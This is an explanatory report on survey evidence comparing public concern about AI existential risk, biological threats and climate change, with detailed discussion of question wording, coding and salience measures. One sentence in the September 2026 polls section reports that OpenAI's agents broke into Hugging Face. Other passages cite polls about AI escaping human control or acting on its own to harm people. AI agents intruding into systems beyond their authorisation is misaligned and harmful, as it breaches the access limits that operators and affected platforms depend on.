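# Public Concern about AI and Biological Catastrophe Compared with Climate Change, and Its Effect on Policy

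## What does it mean for the public to care about a threat, and how is it measured?

Climate change, biological catastrophe and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could each harm people in every country, and pollsters have asked the public about all three. A common interpretation of the answers is that people care a good deal about climate change but much less about engineered pandemics or runaway AI, and that governments therefore neglect those two dangers. Testing this interpretation requires a definition of "care", because many people fear things they don't think about when they vote.

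### The three threats

Climate change is the warming of the planet caused by greenhouse gases from burning fossil fuels and other sources. Its harms (heat, drought, floods, rising seas) have already begun and build up over decades.

Biological risk covers three kinds of event. A natural pandemic starts when a pathogen passes from animals to people, or changes in a way that lets it spread among people. A laboratory accident releases a pathogen that researchers were studying. Much of the debate about such accidents concerns gain-of-function research, in which experiments give a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily. In a deliberate attack, a state or terrorist group releases a pathogen. Biosecurity is the general name for measures against all three. Vaccines and disease surveillance help with any outbreak, but laboratory rules and weapons treaties don't stop viruses that pass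 naturally from animals to people.

AI existential risk is the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. It differs from the everyday harms of AI, such as lost jobs, fraud, faked videos and surveillance, and someone who tells a pollster that AI worries them may be thinking only of those harms. The academic review *Extinction of the human species* lists both AI and climate change among the new dangers that human activity has created.

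Survey items often blur these boundaries. In 2018 GovAI, a research centre on AI policy, asked Americans about a set of global risks, using wording reproduced in its *Appendix B*. Biology appears in three items: the spread of infectious disease, the consequences of synthetic biology, and weapons of mass destruction, the last of which groups biological weapons with nuclear, chemical and radiological ones. No item matches a laboratory leak of an ordinary virus. The climate item describes a failure by governments and businesses to act, so a respondent could rate it likely because they have a low opinion of politicians, without holding any particular view about warming.

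### Concern, salience, support and action

Concern here means how worried people say they are about a threat when a pollster names it. Salience is how much weight an issue has in people's minds and votes when nobody prompts them. Good Authority, a political science website, stresses that salience is relative, because people have limited time and attention for issues. Concern is not limited in this way, since a person can be very worried about twenty things at once.

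Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 people how worried they are about some threat, and 700 answer "very" or "somewhat". The pollster then asks another 1,000 people, chosen in the same way, to name the country's biggest problem. Of these, 300 say the economy, 280 say the government, 120 say immigration, 10 name the threat, and 290 give scattered other answers. So 70% are worried about the threat and 1% call it the top problem, and both figures are correct. But the second question doesn't measure how the other 990 people rank the threat. It might be a close runner-up for hundreds of them, or the thirtieth thing they would think of.

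The political scientist Christopher Wlezien worked out why the two numbers come apart. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, separates the importance of an issue from the degree to which it is a problem. Suppose a person wants the state of affairs on some issue to be *S*, and it is actually *Q*. The gap |*S* − *Q*| is the size of the problem. The person also gives the issue a weight *b*, and the weights across all issues add up to 1. In the simplest version, the person's most important problem is whichever issue has the largest product:

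$$b \times |S - Q|$$

For example, a voter might have a weight of 0.4 and a gap of 5 on prices, for a score of 2.0, and a weight of 0.2 and a gap of 8 on the climate, for a score of 1.6. She would name prices. If inflation then eased and the gap on prices shrank to 3, prices would score 1.2 and she would name the climate, although her view of the climate had not changed.

Using American polls from 1973 to 2000, Wlezien found that mentions of the economy as the most important problem rose when leading economic indicators worsened, and that mentions of foreign affairs rose with dislike of Russia. A fall in the share of people who name a threat may therefore mean only that something else got worse. Asking for the most important "issue" instead of the most important "problem" does not help much. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, found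 strikingly similar answers to the two questions and concluded that a good measure of importance was still missing.

The gap between concern and salience is easy to find in current polling on AI. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reported a poll of 3,008 registered American voters, of whom 27% thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct and 6% put AI among their top two issues. Since 25% held the belief about extinction without ranking AI as a top issue, only about 2% did both. By the same arithmetic, most of the voters who did rank AI highly did not think extinction likely, and presumably had jobs or some other harm in mind. (The headline's "don't care" is too strong, because an issue can matter to someone and still miss a list of two.)

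Support for a policy is different from concern about a threat, and it is easy to express. When GovAI asked people whether they agreed that AI "requires careful management", or words close to that, about 84% agreed and fewer than 5% disagreed. But some respondents, more often the less informed ones, tend to agree with whatever statement they read, a known problem that pollsters call acquiescence. Support can also fall when a question mentions a policy's drawbacks. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* gives an example from January 2003, when 68% of Americans favoured military action in Iraq, but only 43% did so when the question mentioned thousands of possible American casualties. A poll that finds support for strict AI rules or more pandemic spending without mentioning the drawbacks probably overstates how much support would remain once those drawbacks were publicly debated.

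Willingness to act is the rarest of all. In the invented electorate, 800 people might approve of a law against the threat, while 15 would vote against a representative who blocked it. What people say matters to them also doesn't reliably predict how they vote. In *New Measures of Issue Salience*, Niemi and Bartels used American election surveys from 1979 and 1980 in which respondents rated how important different issues were to them. Using these ratings, they found no sign that respondents gave more weight to the issues they rated as important when choosing a candidate, although in theory they should.

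### What the different questions pick up

The usual measure of salience is the most-important-problem question, which George Gallup developed in the 1930s. In July, Gallup (2026) asked 1,200 American adults by telephone, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Gallup also asked a version of the question in 107 countries in 2025, according to *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (Axios, 2026). The question's great strength is that it is open-ended, so people answer in their own words and nobody suggests a threat to them. *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?* (Geer, 1991) tested experimentally whether open answers reflect what people care about, and on balance the results favoured the open format.

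But the question asks about this country today, and the worst outcomes from AI, pathogens and warming are global and mostly in the future. Yeager, Larson and colleagues tested how much this affects the answers in *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities* (2011). In September 2009, they randomly assigned a national sample of 906 Americans to four wordings of the question and counted the first problem each person named.

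| Problem the respondent had to name | Economy or unemployment | Global warming or environment | Disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important, for the country today | 49% | 1% | 0% |
| Most important, for the world today | 32% | 7% | 1% |
| Most important, for the world in future | 21% | 14% | 1% |
| Most serious, for the world in future, if nobody stops it | 10% | 25% | 1% |

Yeager and colleagues separated the effects of these changes in a larger experiment with twelve wordings. Asking about the world instead of the country added about 10 percentage points to mentions of global warming or the environment, asking about the future instead of today added 6, and the clause about nothing being done added 2. Swapping "important" for "serious" made no difference. They did not regard the traditional question as flawed, and it does measure what is on people's minds now. Still, a 1% result on that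 question is weak evidence that people give the climate no priority. Mentions of disease stayed at 1% or less under every wording, even during the swine flu pandemic, so asking about the world and the future does not increase mentions of every global threat.

Researchers then have to sort thousands of free answers into categories. The British Election Study's *How was the text of the most important issue question coded?* describes trained coders who work from a reference guide, with help from software on some waves. The choice of categories can matter as much as the accuracy of the sorting. WashU's *Americans' Top Concerns Reflect Both Common Ground and Partisan Splits* counts individual terms, and only 6.1% to 7.5% of respondents gave even the most frequent one, "inflation". Pollsters get larger numbers by pooling related answers. The table in Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, which runs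 to September 2026, has one line for environment, pollution and climate change together, one for cancer, diseases and viruses, and one for "advancement of computers/technology", but none for AI. Coders might put the answer "AI is taking our jobs" under technology or under unemployment. The numbers are also very small, since 1% of a sample of 1,200 is 12 people.

A pollster can avoid coding open-ended answers by offering a list, but the list influences what people choose. After the 2008 election, Pew Research Center asked voters which single issue had mattered most to them. Among voters who saw the economy on a list, 58% chose it, compared with 35% of those who had to come up with their own answer. When given the list, 8% named something that was not on it, compared with 43% of those answering without it. If a pollster leaves a threat off the list, few respondents will therefore name it. The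 order also affects answers, since people tend to pick items near the top of a list they read and near the end of a list they hear, so careful pollsters shuffle the items. Changes to a list can also look like changes in opinion. YouGov renamed "the environment" as "climate change and the environment" in its tracker *Most important issues facing the US*, and in June 2025 it changed how respondents reach their choice, so a jump across either change may come from the poll rather than a shift in public opinion.

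Surveys about what could cause human extinction use both lists and open-ended questions. YouGov (2022) asked British adults to choose up to three likely causes from a list. Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, asked 1,452 British adults to write in three causes. AI came up in 9% of their answers, compared with 17% in a 2023 poll that used a list, while climate change came up in 58%, compared with 38%. Part of the increase for climate change is due to people naming more causes, since nearly everyone wrote in three and people given the list ticked about two. That should have raised AI's share too, so it can't explain why AI's share was lower. Elsey and Moss speculate that people either don't think of AI until they see it listed, or think of it but feel silly writing it down.

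How answers are grouped affects the ranking here too. Climate change was the most common single answer, but the combined category of war and weapons of mass destruction reached 75%. Elsey and Moss had a separate category for man-made pandemics but counted a bare mention of "diseases" as an ordinary pandemic, so the man-made category may have left out some people who had a laboratory or a weapon in mind. A more basic limitation is that the question asks for three answers even from people who think extinction is almost impossible.

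Rating questions ask people how concerned they are about each threat, or how big a problem it is. They suit comparisons because everyone rates every threat, but they don't measure salience because the pollster has brought the subject up. In 2023 YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were about each of nine possible causes of human extinction. An answer of "very concerned" can mean that the person thinks the event is likely or that it would be terrible. GovAI avoided this ambiguity by asking about the likelihood and the size of the impact separately. About 15% of respondents could not say how large the impact of harmful AI would be, and 16% could not say for synthetic biology, compared with 9% for climate change.

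Those "don't know" answers are relevant to an objection raised in the comments on *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, an online forum post about AI risk polling. One commenter argued that people asked about a danger they know nothing about will still give an answer, but that the answer shifts easily and doesn't affect how they vote. Another largely agreed, but took the same polls as a sign that the public would be very worried if AI ever became a prominent issue. Both can be right, and we can't judge between them from ratings alone.

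Fear ratings work the same way but use a stronger word. In the Chapman University Survey of American Fears, people rate items such as sharks, public speaking and biological warfare on a four-point scale from "very afraid" to "not afraid". The 2025 edition had two items on climate change, one on a new pandemic or major epidemic, and one on biological warfare (Rapoport, Kline and Enterline, 2025, *Survey of American Fears Methods Report*). Its only item naming AI was about machines replacing people at work, so a low rank for AI in that survey would not indicate how much people fear extinction from AI.

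All of these results depend on who answers. The Chapman survey went to English-speaking members of a web panel, and Rapoport and colleagues put its response rate at 2% when they count everyone who declined to join the panel. They weight the results to match the population on age, education, party and frequency of internet use. But weighting cannot fully correct for traits that nobody measured, and people who fill in online surveys for pay, as in the sample that Elsey and Moss used, may well have encountered AI more often than other people have. This is a reason to distrust exact levels of concern more than differences between question wordings. When Yeager and colleagues repeated their experiment on a panel of volunteers, of whom only 2.1% took part, the effects of wording were the same size as in their random samples.

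### The claim to be tested

The claim is that AI and biological risks are less salient to the public than climate change, and that this limits what governments do about them.

The best evidence that the public cares more about climate change than about AI or disease would come from open-ended questions. The same respondents would have to name climate change clearly more often than the other two, under more than one wording and over many months. Evidence that climate change affects more votes would also help. Higher ratings of concern about climate change would not be enough, and neither would its place on a list of causes of extinction. The claim fails if very few people name any of the three threats, just as only 1% named the environment and 1% named technology in Gallup's September 2026 poll. It also fails if climate change leads only when a pollster gives it a broader category than the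 other threats.

The claim that low salience limits policy is harder to establish, because attention and policy affect each other. A fight over a bill, for example, can put an issue in the news. The strongest evidence would be cases where salience rose and action followed, while the costs, the lobbies and the party in power stayed much the same. Strong biosecurity or AI measures that passed while few voters were watching would count against the claim. So would climate measures that stalled when voters cared a great deal, since something else must have blocked them. Public opinion also affects policy through what politicians believe, which polls of the public do not measure. Butler, Walgrave and colleagues found that politicians judge voters' opinions more accurately on issues they think matter to voters, but not necessarily on issues that actually do.

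## How do AI, biological threats and climate change rank when the same people are asked about all three?

When Gallup asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, climate change no longer leads AI. In October 2026, 1% named the environment, pollution or climate change, 1% named the advancement of computers or technology, and fewer than 0.5% named cancer, diseases or viruses. Economic problems of all kinds were named by 28% in July, 38% in August, 31% in September and 38% in October. The ten-point rise from July to August was ten times the share that named the environment, pollution or climate change in October.

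Gallup has no separate category for AI, and its coders may file some answers that name AI outside the technology category. The share of people who named AI could therefore be a little lower than the 1% recorded for technology, or somewhat higher. It is unlikely to be much higher, because if 5% had named AI, coders would have had to put at least two-thirds of those answers in other categories.

October's figures also can't be used to rank the three threats. In a sample the size of Gallup's July sample (2026), the sampling error on a share of 1% is about plus or minus 0.6 percentage points, before allowing for weighting. Rounding adds more uncertainty, because a reported 1% could be anything from 0.5% to just under 1.5%.

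In the spring of 2025, Gallup (2025) listed seven readings together. The environment stood at 1% or 2% in six of them, diseases reached 1% in two, and technology never reached 0.5%. Because the gap between the environment and technology appeared month after month, it was probably real, though tiny. Technology has since caught up, but the change amounts to perhaps ten people in a sample, so it is weak evidence about how far the salience of AI has risen.

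People in other countries give similar answers. Between March and October 2025, Gallup put a version of the question to about 1,000 people aged 15 and over in each of 107 countries, according to Axios. Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026) sorts the answers into 12 broad categories. In the median country, 23% named the economy, 3% the environment or climate, and 3% health. The health figure probably includes many people who were thinking of hospitals or the cost of treatment, so it is only an upper limit on the share who named epidemics. In its press release, Gallup concludes that day-to-day experience shapes what people name more than external indicators do on their own. If so, people would be less likely to name a threat whose worst effects most of them have not yet felt.

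The World Risk Poll is even narrower, because it asks about risks to people's daily safety. Vigers (2026), in *Americans Lead World in Viewing Politics as Risk to Safety*, reports that one in ten Americans named politics as the top risk, and that no other country rated it higher. Someone who thinks AI or an engineered virus could kill billions of people in 2040 might still answer politics or crime, so a low score for either threat would be weak evidence of how seriously people take it.

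### Fear ratings in the United States

About half of Americans say they fear each of the three threats when a pollster names it. The Chapman survey of American fears is the most useful source because the same people rate a long list of items. In 2025, 1,015 adults took it online between 24 March and 8 April, with a margin of error of 3.6 percentage points, according to Rapoport and colleagues.

Chapman University's *The Complete List of Fears 2025* (2025) ranks 67 items by the share of people who were "afraid" or "very afraid". Biological warfare (12th, 52.3%) ranked ahead of AI replacing people in the workforce (17th, 49.2%), global warming and climate change (18th, 48.8%), and a new pandemic or major epidemic (25th, 45.2%).

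So biological threats ranked both first and last among the three, depending on the item chosen. The result for climate change also depends on the item. The share afraid of climate change "impacting where I live" was 41.5%, seven points below the general item. Pollution of drinking water, at 54.5%, ranked above every item on AI, disease and climate, and pollution is the environmental worry that makes the top ten in Chapman University's (2025) key findings. Someone could use these figures to claim that Americans fear environmental problems most, that they fear biological threats most, or that they fear AI more than climate change, though the last claim would rest on a gap of 0.4 points, or about four people.

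In 2024, fear of AI replacing workers (46.8%) was just behind fear of climate change (47.7%), according to Chapman University's *The Complete List of Fears 2024* (2024), and a year later it was just ahead. Chapman's *Survey of American Fears Wave 10 (2024) and Wave 11 (2025) Compared* (2025) leaves the 2024 figure for this AI item blank, so the wording may have changed. It also shows that fear of a pandemic rose from 41.2% to 45.2%, while fear of biological warfare barely changed. None of these changes is large enough to rule out chance.

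The 2026 survey drew much more attention. Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026) reported that two fears about AI had entered the top ten for the first time. Harm to the political process ranked third and harm to the economy seventh, both above climate change. Fears that AI would harm the environment, jobs and personal relationships also made the top 25, with jobs and relationships just below climate change.

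*Yapay Zekâ Kaygısı Amerikalıların En Büyük Korkuları Arasına İlk Kez Girdi!*, Ayhan's Turkish account of the survey, gives the percentages for the top ten fears. They include AI harming politics at 51.9%, AI harming the economy at 49.7%, and biological warfare, in ninth place, at 48.2%. Climate change was not in the top ten, so its figure can be no higher than the 47.3% for a terrorist attack, which ranked tenth.

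This is good evidence that Americans now fear some effects of AI at least as much as they fear climate change, but much weaker evidence that fear of AI rose. The researchers first asked about these two harms in 2026, so neither could have appeared in an earlier top ten. Reaching the top ten also took a lower percentage that year. The tenth-placed fear stood at 47.3%, down from 52.7% in 2025, and even the perennial top fear, corrupt government officials, dropped from 69.1% to 61.1%. At their 2026 percentages, AI harming politics would have ranked 13th in the 2025 list and AI harming the economy 17th.

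Losing jobs to AI, the only AI fear on both lists, ranked outside the top ten in 2026, so its share was at most 47.3%, compared with 49.2% the year before. These figures show no increase, but the interviews took place in the spring and would have missed any rise later in the year.

Biological warfare shows the same trap from the other side. It climbed from 12th to 9th while the share of people who feared it fell by about four points. Christopher Bader, a sociologist who leads the survey, suggested that rising fears of biological warfare and terrorism might reflect a general uncertainty after the conflict with Iran. But fewer people reported either fear than in 2025, and both moved up only because other fears fell further. (If the 2026 sample was about as large as the previous one, a four-point drop could also be chance.)

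According to the headline of *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI* (Tangermann, 2026), Americans fear AI more than a loved one getting cancer. In the figures behind that headline, 51.9% feared AI harming politics and 51.8% feared a loved one becoming seriously ill, a difference of 0.1 percentage points. Fewer people feared AI harming the economy than feared the death of a loved one (50.6%). Near the end, the article quotes Ashley Wendell Kranjac's caution that the top ten "doesn't tell the full story".

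AI's rank also depends on how many items name it. The Chapman survey had one such item in 2025 and at least five in 2026. People fear some harms more than others, so the highest of five scores will usually exceed a single score on the same subject. All five items concern harms to institutions, livelihoods, nature or relationships, so the 2026 ranking still doesn't measure fear of extinction from AI.

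### When the question is about extinction

Climate change ranks higher when pollsters ask what might end humanity. YouGov's 2023 poll of Americans listed nine possible causes, and AI ranked below nuclear weapons, world war, a pandemic and climate change. In the British survey by Elsey and Moss of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, 37% of answers mentioned pandemics. Climate change was mentioned much more often than that, and AI much less.

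British respondents named climate change more than six times as often as AI when they wrote in their own causes, but only about twice as often when they chose from a list in 2023. The list result is closer to how people judge the two threats when they consider both, because written-in answers also reflect how readily each threat comes to mind.

Both surveys predate most of the recent advances in AI, and we can't tell from an early British survey how Americans or anyone else would answer in late 2026. More recent polls on extinction tend not to compare the threats. Tangermann cites a Politico poll from September 2026 in which roughly two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. An even larger share of the same people might have said this about climate change, so the poll doesn't show which threat ranks higher.

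In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. Many leading AI researchers and company heads signed it. Rethink Priorities asked Americans whether they agreed with the statement, and in a follow-up survey asked people to explain their answers. Those who rejected it often said that other problems should come first, and many of them named climate change.

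They evidently thought that giving AI more priority would mean giving climate change less. The statement itself may have encouraged this, because it mentions pandemics and nuclear war but not climate change, and a reader who cares about the climate could easily object to the omission. Some people may also have cited climate change when their real reason was that they found the AI scenario far-fetched. The answers come only from people who disagreed with the statement, so they show one source of resistance to the AI cause but not how the public as a whole ranks the two threats.

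### Risk rankings in other countries

Climate change leads most clearly in large developing countries. Kekst CNC's *Munich Security Index* (2026), published by the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on international security, covers how people see many risks to their own country. It includes the seven rich democracies of the G7, along with Brazil, India, China and South Africa. Taken together, the public in those last four countries has put environmental risks at the top in every edition since 2021.

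People in the G7 worry most about cyberattacks, economic or financial crises and disinformation, according to Kekst CNC's *A Fragmenting Risk Landscape and Its Implications for Business Strategy* (2026). About three-quarters of respondents in Germany and Britain, and 70% in Japan, called cyberattacks a serious risk to their nation. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Threats Lead G7 Risk Index, Disinformation Ranks Third* reports that cyberattacks ranked only eighth in Brazil, India, China and South Africa. A claim that the public ranks climate change first may therefore be true of India but not of Germany.

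Even in the countries where climate change leads, its lead needs to be read with caution because the index has three environmental items: extreme weather and forest fires, the destruction of natural habitats, and climate change in general. These took the first three places in the Munich Security Conference's *Munich Security Index 2025* (2025) when all the countries were combined. Someone worried about climate change can express that worry three times, which makes the environment look stronger in the ranking than it would with a single item.

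A risk can also keep its rank while worry about it falls. The share of people who see climate change as an imminent risk to their country has declined in both groups of countries since 2021 and reached a new low in 2025, according to Kekst CNC, but climate change remained first in the four developing countries.

Biological threats and AI appear in the Munich rankings but are rarely near the top. China is an exception for biology, as respondents there ranked the use of biological weapons by an aggressor among the leading risks in the 2025 edition, alongside nuclear weapons and the United States. They seem to be thinking about hostile states, much as Americans do when they rate biological warfare above a new pandemic. The risk from autonomous robots and AI has risen twelve places in five years, according to Brandsit's *New threat hierarchy*. As with the Chapman results, a rise in rank does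 not by itself show that many more people are worried, because concern about other risks may have fallen.

A 30-country survey published by Ipsos (2026) in November covers a threat closer to AI existential risk. It found that 66% of respondents believed an AI-based defence system could become a threat to humanity, and Ipsos describes the fear of such a system escaping human control as one of the fastest-growing in its research. More people saw a real threat in disinformation (77%) or in hacking for fraud or espionage (76%). Loss of control over AI therefore now worries many people in many countries when a pollster raises it, but still fewer than the harms they already encounter online.

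### Why the order changes with the question

The table below lists the surveys with comparable percentages. Only percentages in the same row can be compared, because the questions differ too much from row to row.

| Survey | Who answered | What they had to do | Climate | Biology | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, October 2026 | US adults (1,200 in the July round) | Name the country's most important problem | 1% (with environment and pollution) | Under 0.5% (with cancer) | 1% (all technology) |
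| Gallup, March–October 2025 | About 1,000 people in each of 107 countries | Name their country's most important problem | 3% (with environment) | 3% (all health) | No figure |
| Chapman University, March–April 2025 | 1,015 US adults | Rate how afraid they are of each item | 48.8% | Biological warfare 52.3%, pandemic 45.2% | Jobs 49.2% |
| Chapman survey, spring 2026, from Ayhan | US adults | Rate how afraid they are of each item | 47.3% at most | Biological warfare 48.2% | Politics 51.9%, economy 49.7% |
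| Elsey and Moss, published 2024 | 1,452 British adults | Write in three likely causes of human extinction | 58% | Pandemics 37% | 9% |

The first two rows differ from the next two mostly because of whether the survey listed problems or asked people to name one themselves. Almost all of the apparent concern about climate change, AI and disease disappears when people have to name a problem themselves. In the United States, a wide partisan split also limits how widespread concern about climate change can be, whichever way the question is asked.

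Prompting can't explain why climate change ranks so high in the British survey, because people there also had to think of their own answers. The subject of the question explains it. Gallup asks about one country today, while Elsey and Moss asked about all of humanity, with no set time frame. This fits the 2009 experiment by Yeager and colleagues, in which questions about the world's future drew far more mentions of the environment.

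AI might also rank higher when people are asked about a longer period. In the World Economic Forum's annual survey of experts and leaders, adverse outcomes of AI ranked 30th among risks for the next two years and 5th for the next ten, as Scoop's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) reports. Extreme weather fell from second place in the two-year outlook. The respondents follow global risks for a living, so their answers can't stand in for public opinion, but they suggest that a question about the country "today" could understate worry about AI as well as about the climate. The Yeager experiment can't test this because few people in 2009 had any reason to name AI.

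The remaining differences come from exactly what the pollster names. "Climate change" covers both a local flood and a planetary disaster, so people with very different fears can all choose it. That may partly explain its advantage in surveys on extinction, where respondents need a fairly specific scenario in mind to choose AI or engineered pathogens.

Climate change ranks above AI and biological threats when people think about the long-term future of the world, and also on national risk in Brazil, India, China and South Africa combined. In the United States, it has no clear lead over AI on either fear or salience in 2026. Its lead over disease on Gallup's open question has lasted longer but is about one percentage point, while the economy drew 38% on the same question.

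## How worried is the public about AI, and is it worried about extinction?

In early 2023, most Americans worried little about AI. That April, Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 US adults how much they worried, in their daily lives, about AI's negative effects on themselves and on society. It estimated that 72% worried only a little or not at all, 21% a fair amount, and fewer than 10% a lot or more. While 48% expected AI to do more good than harm, 31% expected the reverse.

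In a YouGov poll from about the same time, however, 46% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. Because "concerned" can refer to how likely extinction is or to how bad it would be, Rethink Priorities asked separately how likely people thought it was within a given period. Only 9% thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within fifty.

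The two polls don't contradict each other, because people can tell a pollster they are concerned about something without worrying about it day to day. Most of the large numbers from 2026 come from questions about concern, so the right comparison is with YouGov's 46%, not with the 28% who worried a fair amount or more in daily life.

### How concern has changed since 2023

Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI are rare because most surveys capture a single moment. Pew Research Center is an exception, having asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that the share who are more concerned rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, then stopped rising, and was 52% again in June 2026.

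The total stayed flat between 2023 and 2026, but the share rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64. The question also can't detect deepening concern, because a person who was uneasy in 2023 and is frightened in 2026 gives the same answer both times.

Other questions do show a rise. The share of Americans who said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose from 44% in April 2025 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2025) to 55% in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Over the same period, the share who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%, and the share of employed people concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete rose from 21% to 30%. Gallup found that 27% of workers feared losing their jobs to technology, up seven points in a year (Saad, *More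 U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, 2026).

In YouGov's polling, concern about extinction fell from 46% in 2023 to 36% in late 2024, as MarketingProfs reported. It has almost certainly risen since then. In 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, so the overall share is above 36% unless moderates are far less worried than either group. Since 2023, concern has risen by 19 points among liberals but has hardly changed among conservatives, who were at 45%.

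### The polls of September 2026

Three large American polls asked about AI in September 2026, when warnings about it were widely reported. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in the days before the first poll, a researcher quit the AI company Anthropic and accused it of "gambling with our lives", and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on American AI companies to slow down together. The results may therefore show a peak in concern.

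The polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% called the risk of advanced AI destroying humanity "almost certain", 20% "significant" and 26% "moderate". Landymore adds that 22% saw a very small risk or none. The "two-thirds" in news reports is 63% and includes the people who chose "moderate"; 37% chose "almost certain" or "significant".

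Politico's question set no deadline, so its results can't be compared with the 9% and 22% that Rethink Priorities found for ten and fifty years. YouGov's 2023 poll is a closer match because it also set no deadline. In that poll, 17% thought AI was "very likely" to cause human extinction, and another 27% thought it "somewhat likely". Politico's "almost certain" is stronger than "very likely", so the most convinced group has probably grown, but the two polls can't show by how much.

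At the end of the month, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which has the same title as the March release, found even more concern. Some 73% of Americans were very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 25% were not. The table compares the main September results with the most similar ones from March.

| Subject | March 2026 | September 2026 |
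|---|---|---|
| Effect on daily life (same question both times) | 55% more harm than good, 34% more good than harm | 53% more harm than good, 34% more good than harm |
| Concern | 80% concerned about AI (38% very) | 73% concerned that AI could threaten human survival (38% very) |
| Rules | 74% thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI | 91% thought guardrails important, 86% supported independent safety standards |
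| Pace | 51% said AI was moving faster than they expected | 30% wanted companies to stop until safety evaluations are possible, 47% wanted them to slow down |

On the only question in the table that Quinnipiac repeated, the share of people who expect AI to harm their daily lives did not rise, despite six months of alarming news. It fell by two points, well within the March poll's margin of error of 3.3 points. The share had risen earlier, between April 2025 and March 2026.

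The row on concern is harder to interpret. Both times, 38% of people were "very concerned", although the September question was about extinction. One would expect such an extreme outcome to worry fewer people than AI in general. Perhaps fear of extinction grew over the summer while expectations about daily life did not change, which would fit the news. Or perhaps many respondents are generally uneasy about AI and answer any question about its dangers the same way. Quinnipiac reported no figure on extinction in March, so its polls can't show which explanation is right.

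The Associated Press, a news agency, and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, ran the third poll, interviewing 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

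The Quinnipiac question on safety standards is better evidence of support for regulation, because it mentioned a drawback. It asked whether companies should have to meet independent standards "even if it slows down AI development", and still only 9% were opposed. (Many respondents may not have seen slower AI as much of a drawback, of course.)

### What people have in mind

Quinnipiac also asked people which of two dangers concerned them more. More than half (52%) chose humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. These answers don't separate people with everyday worries from people worried about extinction. Someone who fears that a terrorist will use AI to design a pathogen would choose human misuse, and such an attack could be as deadly as anything a rogue agent might do. The 33% is also a large share for an idea that most people knew only from films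 until recently. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports on a poll from the same month in which most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

When people rate a list of harms, far more are concerned about everyday ones than about human extinction. In a March 2026 YouGov survey on the effects of technology, 84% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about misinformation, 83% about personal privacy, 79% about children's development and 76% about government surveillance. Only 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race, and some of them may have been thinking of nuclear weapons, since the question did not specify AI.

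Worry about children extends to their schooling. In the March Quinnipiac University Poll, 64% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in education, up from 54% a year earlier. Opinion on health care was almost evenly divided, so people don't answer negatively to every question about AI. On political advertising, 38% wanted the federal government to ban AI-generated images and audio, and another 45% wanted it to require disclosure.

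More people expect AI to cause job losses than any other harm. According to McClain and Park, 71% of Americans think AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. In Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), Minnesota truck driver Ron Theusch told the Associated Press that his main concern was job losses, including his own, but he also brought up *Terminator*, a film in which robots come back to kill people. One person can hold both fears, but a poll that asks for a single answer would record only the one about jobs.

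People mostly expect these job losses to fall on others. In a survey by YouGov (2026) in early April, 64% thought AI would reduce the number of jobs in the country, but only 36% of employed people were concerned about losing their own job, hours or pay. The gap was similar for AI's effects in general, with 46% expecting a negative effect on society and 28% on their own lives. This may partly explain why so few Americans name AI as the country's top problem.

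Many people also distrust AI companies. When YouGov had an AI interviewer hold open-ended conversations about AI, 32% of respondents talked about corporate responsibility. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. But about half of the respondents in the Politico poll thought that executives who warn of human extinction are sincere, and 26% thought they were marketing their products, according to The Express Tribune.

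### Do warnings about extinction crowd out other worries?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing, as some critics argue. They ran three online experiments at the University of Zurich between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants. The first and third used only Americans, and the second used equal numbers of Americans and Britons.

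Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into four groups. One read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity, a second read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times. Participants then rated statements about AI's existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. By the third experiment, they separately rated whether AI could cause the outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how significant it would be.

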